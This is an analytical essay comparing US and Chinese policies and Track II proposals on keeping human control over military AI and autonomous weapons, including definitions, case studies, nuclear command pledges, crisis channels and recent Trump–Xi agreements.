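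Weapons in China's "acceptable" class must always stay under human control and allow a person to intervene at any time. The American directive has no such rule for weapons with a human out of the loop. Many real weapons would fall between China's two classes, because they are too discriminating to ban but cannot guarantee that a person will always be able to intervene. China also warns in the working paper that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence, and it sees no humanitarian concern in autonomy that plays no part in killing, such as a reconnaissance drone's. The American directive also excludes unarmed platforms.

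A CISS study of the coalitions in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons helps explain China's position. In *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* ("The coalition politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"), Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) used negotiating documents, 21 interviews with members of national delegations and notes from six sessions of the talks. They found that the phrase "human control" had moved the talks on from a circular argument about autonomy and automation, partly because it was vague enough for each side to read its own position into it.

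The United States had preferred "human judgment". With Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and later South Korea, it favoured voluntary good practices. A group of thirteen, including Costa Rica, the Philippines and Palestine, wanted a binding treaty. China belonged to neither group. Like the thirteen, it supports a ban, but its definition would let a major military power build most of what it wants.

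Zhu and his co-authors attribute the split to differences in weapons research, negotiating resources and historical experience. Countries that cannot build these weapons have little to lose from a ban. Some poorer states sent one delegate or an intern to the talks, and others missed sessions. Memories of nuclear tests in the Pacific also made it easy to believe that rich countries would test new weapons on other people's territory. Zhu and his co-authors thought a new protocol might eventually emerge but would probably fall short of the strict control the thirteen wanted. Support for the phrase has since grown. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025.

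### Three cases

A loitering munition circles over an area and dives onto a target when it finds one. If it chooses the target itself, it is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, and legal if it meets the directive's conditions. It is probably not "unacceptable" to China, since it might attack only tanks, run fixed software and obey a recall signal. Whether it is "acceptable" depends on the radio link, which operators need in order to intervene. CSIS explains that jamming can cut most drones off from their operators, which is a strong reason to build drones that can continue alone, when nobody can intervene. CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous, although it also says that no country has yet fielded a drone that handles everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike.

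When a missile defence system such as the American Phalanx, Aegis or Patriot fires automatically while an operator watches and can override it, the directive counts it as autonomous, with a human on the loop. China's diplomats could accept it because a person can intervene. Yet it would fail the Chinese glossary's test of meaningful human control if nobody confirmed each shot before it was fired. A crew facing twenty incoming missiles in one minute would have three seconds to decide on each. The American test is easier to meet because a trained crew could make the informed decision it requires when switching the system to automatic.

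The hardest case is Israel's Lavender system, software that produced lists of suspected Hamas members but did not itself fire weapons. Jeong and Yeo cite reports that operators spent as little as 20 seconds checking each name, a rate at which one officer could approve 180 people an hour. The directive does not apply to software that is not itself a weapon system, and it would normally classify the weapon used in the strike as semi-autonomous because a human approved the target. That approval also means that the system is not fully autonomous under China's UN definition. The strike might also meet the Chinese glossary's test, at least formally, because a person confirmed the target beforehand. It is most likely to fail the American test of meaningful human control, because 20 seconds is rarely enough to learn whether an attack would be lawful. However, that test comes from an unofficial glossary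 and is not binding.

CSIS wants to close this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon. Its proposed definition covers any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would still exclude a Lavender-style list as long as someone clicked "approve". Elsewhere, CSIS suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This would cover the list, but might also cover much ordinary intelligence software.

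### When approval is a formality

Sun Chenghao comes closest to addressing the difficulty with the target list. In his reply to Sisson, he argues that whether a human is in, on or out of the loop affects accountability and escalation, and that the right choice depends on the task. He wants a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He thinks some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually run without one if people could verify their reliability and trace their actions. He also warns that the nominal human role in many systems is often reduced to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". A government should therefore have to show that its control is real.

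This is a better standard than counting button presses, but Sun does not explain how a government would meet it. Records of how long operators take and how often they reject a recommendation would be a start. An officer who approved 180 names an hour and rejected none for a month would be hard to describe as exercising control. But militaries are unlikely to show such records to rivals, and a low rejection rate could also mean that the software was good. Sun's division between tasks also has a weak point, because the same program may be used to monitor a street for intelligence and later to nominate a house there as a target.

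Xiao and Zhu suggest organising the problem differently, through research into a scale of autonomy and intelligence on which experts could place existing weapons using public information. A shared scale would let negotiators discuss particular levels instead of arguing over whether a weapon was "autonomous" at all. But as Kahl pointed out, an outsider can hardly tell whether a drone contains AI, let alone how much autonomy the software gives it. A software update could also quickly move a weapon to another level without any change visible in satellite images.

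American senators have also considered sorting weapons. A draft bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the defence secretary categorise autonomous weapons and AI tools by the level of human judgment needed to reduce the danger to civilians and the department's own personnel. This is closer to Sun's idea than to Xiao and Zhu's, because two equally autonomous drones could need very different supervision if one hunted submarines and the other flew over a city. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 10 June a Senate committee adopted much of a similar proposal by Senators Coons and Reed, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

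### Chinese commanders and their machines

China's armed forces have their own rule that AI may assist commanders but cannot replace them. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the military's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over operations using AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. The newspaper's writers also use the loop terms and describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy but keep the power to intervene.

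Lim doubts that the military can keep this promise, because it is losing the commanders it depends on. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 have now gone, leaving only Xi and a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim sees both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as responses to Xi's distrust of his officers, with Xi hoping that machines will make up for those whose competence he doubts.

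The purges are documented, but the link to AI is Lim's interpretation. Keyword counts show what the military's leadership was willing to print, and Lim accepts that they are evidence of "institutional commitment", not of what officers privately believe. Neither the counts nor the vacancies show that a machine has made a decision that belonged to a commander. The purges could also lead to less reliance on AI, since a leader who trusts so few of his generals may be just as reluctant to let their staffs hand decisions to software he cannot question. The more immediate risk may be the one Sun described, in which an inexperienced officer keeps final authority but approves whatever the system recommends.

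## Proposals for mutual restraint compared with US policy

Members of the CISS–Brookings dialogue have proposed bans on certain military uses of AI, exchanges of information between the US and Chinese armed forces, and ways to communicate when something goes wrong. Each proposal reflects only the views of the person who made it. Neither government had publicly endorsed the most recent ones by mid-September 2026, according to the Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

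### Limits on use

The teams released no glossaries or reports in the early years, but their leaders described the talks once, in paired essays in Noema magazine titled *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Fu Ying headed CISS, and John Allen, a retired Marine general, headed Brookings. Allen listed off-limits targets first among the subjects of the talks. The experts asked whether AI-enabled weapons needed new limits on what they could attack, and whether there should be "AI-free zones". The essays leave both questions open and name no target or zone that the two sides agreed to protect. The experts also discussed whether countries should promise not to corrupt each other's training data, for instance in ways that make a weapon mistake civilian targets for military ones.

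Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons was out of reach and their spread through armed forces "all but inevitable", so she preferred to hold them to existing international law. She also wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would ban every decision-support system, since no software feels responsible for anything, but the rest of her essay suggests that she did not mean this.

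Allen argued that the two countries should act early, while most AI-enabled weapons were immature, because militaries would resist giving up systems they had already paid for and built into their plans. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. By Allen's reasoning, restraint would now be harder for the Pentagon to accept than in 2020.

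In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl proposes two pledges. In the first, each country would promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders direct nuclear forces. The second would require a person to authorise any use of a weapon during routine peacetime encounters, such as air intercepts and the shadowing of ships.

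The second pledge is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows some weapons to attack without anyone approving the target. It still might not have prevented the hypothetical collision at the reef, because the drone boat hit the frigate without firing, and Country A could argue that steering a boat is not "weapons employment". To cover such a collision, the pledge would have to include dangerous manoeuvres as well as shots.

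Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) presents an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security. It appears to contain the paired essays by Melanie Sisson and Fudan University's Jiang Tianjiao that Baptista and Chen described that month. Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise both countries could use the phrase to justify different levels of autonomy.

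These limits permit more than Kahl's. If a president ordered an AI tool to find and disable the other side's missile-warning network, that would break Kahl's pledge but meet Sisson's condition, because a human started the attack, and probably Jiang's as well. All three proposals would also let human hackers do the same damage without AI, which would give the targeted government just as much reason to fear a nuclear strike. A promise not to interfere with each other's NC3 by any means would close this gap, but both militaries would have to give up an option they may want in a war.

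### Two meanings of "red line"

Jiang and Sun Chenghao both use "red lines" to mean prohibitions. Sun asks the major technological powers to agree on military uses of AI that are strictly off limits, and hopes these limits will come to work like taboos. Xiao Qian instead uses the phrase for sensitive areas in which China and the United States cannot cooperate. She asks both governments to define these areas, stop enlarging them, and work together on safer subjects such as testing practice and safety principles.

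If an American official called nuclear command a red line, a reader of Sun might expect an offer to restrict AI there, while a reader of Xiao might expect a refusal to discuss it. A government also cannot negotiate a ban on a subject it refuses to discuss. Xiao does not think nuclear weapons have to stay off-limits for discussion, and cites the Lima statement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over their use, as proof that governments can reach agreement despite security concerns.

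Sun's prohibitions would still allow some AI in nuclear command. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, he calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and says both countries should also consider the benefits. He would divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and identify the risk in each. For example, software that predicts when a radio will need repair is much less dangerous than software used to warn a general of incoming missiles. Sun's view is compatible with Kahl's pledge, which concerns AI used against the other side's nuclear command rather than AI inside a country's own.

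Sun also proposes that Britain, France and Russia adopt the Lima principle, and that China and the United States apply it to other strategic systems with "high deterrence potential". He leaves the list of systems open and suggests that Track II experts begin by defining the term. They would find this hard, because plausible candidates include long-range conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyber weapons, and some cyber weapons work too fast for a person to approve each step.

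### Telling the other side more

Most of Kahl's other proposals concern information. He suggests that both militaries use the same categories for failures and incidents and the same definitions of dangerous actions. They would exchange their principles for testing AI in weapons, surveillance and command systems, and their processes for documenting those tests, but not code. Each would notify the other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms or other autonomous systems, and afterwards report what it had learned about safety. Sun also proposes notice of deployments, joint crisis simulations and reports after operations. Qi Haotian is more cautious and would share test practices only in the future and in a limited form.

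In 2021, Zhu Rongsheng suggested that experts start with something easier, by swapping translations of official documents and explaining them to each other. He also hoped they would write a joint AI glossary, as Chinese and American specialists had once done for nuclear security. The dialogue produced two separate glossaries instead.

One fear about exchanges on testing is that they will help a rival build better weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that talks could avoid core technical information and focus on how institutions govern AI. It cites the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States shared even with the Soviet Union. RAND thinks a history of engagement made that possible, and that the lack of one impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. The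 precedent is encouraging, but the lock did not make a Soviet warhead more useful in a war. Better testing, by contrast, would make a Chinese or American drone more likely to hit an enemy warship as well as less likely to hit a fishing boat by mistake.

### A channel for checking facts

Once the boat has hit the frigate, officers need facts about that boat. Qi proposes a channel only for checking "whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Its users would not try to settle blame or end the crisis. They would fill in a short template with the time of the anomaly, the sector it affected, how confident they were about who caused it, any signs of spoofing, and the steps they had taken to contain it.

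In the reef case, Country A might report within minutes that one boat behaved abnormally between 2.02 and 2.09 p.m., that it does not yet know why, and that it has recalled every other boat running the same software. Country B could check the last claim by watching the boats turn round. This would give Country B a reason to wait, though it would not prove that the collision was an accident.

Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for similar messages. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She thinks these would be hard to staff because much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities, while the authority to manage a crisis is in government. Kahl, who worries about fakes, wants both sides to promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate official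 communications, and to agree on ways to verify a voice or a text.

Baptista and Chen report that Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts Chinese officials would answer a crisis channel promptly. She notes that they refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023, and says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

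Dong Ting, writing in the 2026 collection about disinformation, draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War. One of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy in 1962 took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode, and the hotline that opened the following year gave leaders time to think in several later crises. That hotline replaced slow cables, but the delays Freeman describes come from a slow bureaucracy. Qi's template might help if Chinese leaders approved it in advance and let duty officers fill it in, though according to Freeman, junior officers seldom have that freedom.

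### Can either side check?

Kahl himself raises the most serious objection to limits on use, which he calls the "double-distinguishability problem". Outsiders can hardly tell whether a drone contains AI, and the same software may run on both civilian and military networks. Inspectors given enough access to check might find weaknesses to exploit, so governments have good reason to keep them out. The problem is more serious for some proposals than for others.

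| Proposal | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|
| No use of AI against NC3 | An intrusion, if it is detected, but probably not whether AI carried it out |
| Human authorisation in routine encounters | That a weapon was used, but not who or what authorised it |
| Notice of AI-enabled exercises | A large exercise held without notice, but not which of the drones used AI |
| Exchange of testing methods | The documents, but not whether engineers follow them |
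| Channel for checking anomalies | Whether anyone answers, and whether later evidence fits the answer |

Kahl replies that the two sides should start with steps neither would regret even if the other cheated. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reaches a similar position by treating the official talks as voluntary confidence-building measures. Their argument is convincing for the channel and the notices, because a country that gives notice of an exercise loses little if its rival does not. It is less convincing for the pledge on nuclear command, because a military that kept the pledge while its rival secretly broke it could be at a real disadvantage in a war.

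US restraint has depended on rivals' behaviour before. Zhu recalls that Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, but would have to reconsider if rivals such as China and Russia were more willing to do so. If neither side can see which decisions the other has delegated to machines, a rumour might be enough to make the United States reconsider.

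### Voluntary practice or UN rules

China submitted its position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference on 13 December 2021. The paper asks all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible and to prevent an arms race. It also warns that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. The United States launched its counterpart, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. In Qi's summary, the declaration calls for military AI that complies with international law and for safeguards against bias, accidents and unintended escalation. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that 54 other countries support the declaration.

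Qi finds the two texts compatible "in spirit". They differ mainly over who should make the rules. China wants widely accepted rules negotiated under the UN, while the United States has promoted voluntary practices through its own framework. China also warns against an arms race, whereas Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The two countries differ less in conduct than in language, since China aims in its latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Qi admits that neither side is willing to look weak in military AI.

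The international summits on responsible AI in the military domain have not brought the United States and China closer. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but declined to join the declaration at the 2026 summit.

American policy put more weight on speed in 2026. Besides the January memo and the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon, now the Department of War, insisted on access to the most capable AI "without guardrails", as CNAS (2026) put it in March. The Irregular Warfare Center says the administration has not rescinded the Political Declaration but appears to pay it little attention. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for Congress to write safeguards into the annual defence bill.

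This weakens one argument for talking to Beijing. Sceptics say an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China, which has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments such as the 2015 deal on cybersecurity. CNAS replied in May that American diplomats could negotiate with confidence because their country had an established policy on military AI. A month later Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise a central part of that policy. CNAS also makes a stronger argument, that talks let the United States warn a rival how it would respond to particular acts, which can strengthen deterrence.

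### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun says it covered the risks of the technology, global governance and other matters of mutual concern. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled. They advise both countries to send senior officials and real technical experts next time, and to limit the talks to exchanging technical practices, leaving out arms control and export controls.

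On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, keeping a human in the loop has historically also meant having people check the information from warning systems. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could replace those people with software and still honour it.

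Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says the dialogue with CISS laid five years of groundwork for the Lima statement, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* gives it some credit for Geneva too. Brookings has an obvious interest in the claim, and the American side supported continued human control of nuclear launch before the dialogue began. Zhu records that Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, promised this in September 2019, a month before the first round. CNAS attributes Xi's agreement to "a year of grinding diplomacy".

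Official talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. In early September, Xiao criticised both governments' preparations. She wrote that Washington was asking for talks while expanding its sanctions, and that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda.

Later that month the two presidents agreed in Washington on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" (super intelligence), Trump's preferred name for AI. The announcements do not specify whether an "incident" includes a drone collision or only something like the escape of an advanced model. Lonergan points out that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification.

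They also only partly answer the complaint by Gregory Allen of CSIS that China's military refused to discuss AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, prepared the September agreement for the American side and met a Chinese vice premier. According to Baptista and Chen, the arms control department of China's foreign ministry has formal responsibility for AI. China's disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control, but he is a diplomat, not a military officer. CNAS suggests that the presidents order the recently revived talks between the two militaries to take up the subject, which would test whether Allen's complaint still holds.

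Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes the agreement more narrowly, as covering major strikes, and adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

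Bessent's version goes well beyond the Lima agreement because it covers conventional weapons, but it might still change very little. The Pentagon could say it already complies, because a commander who releases an autonomous weapon is "involved" in what follows. A Chinese officer using the CISS glossary's test, however, would expect someone to confirm the target.
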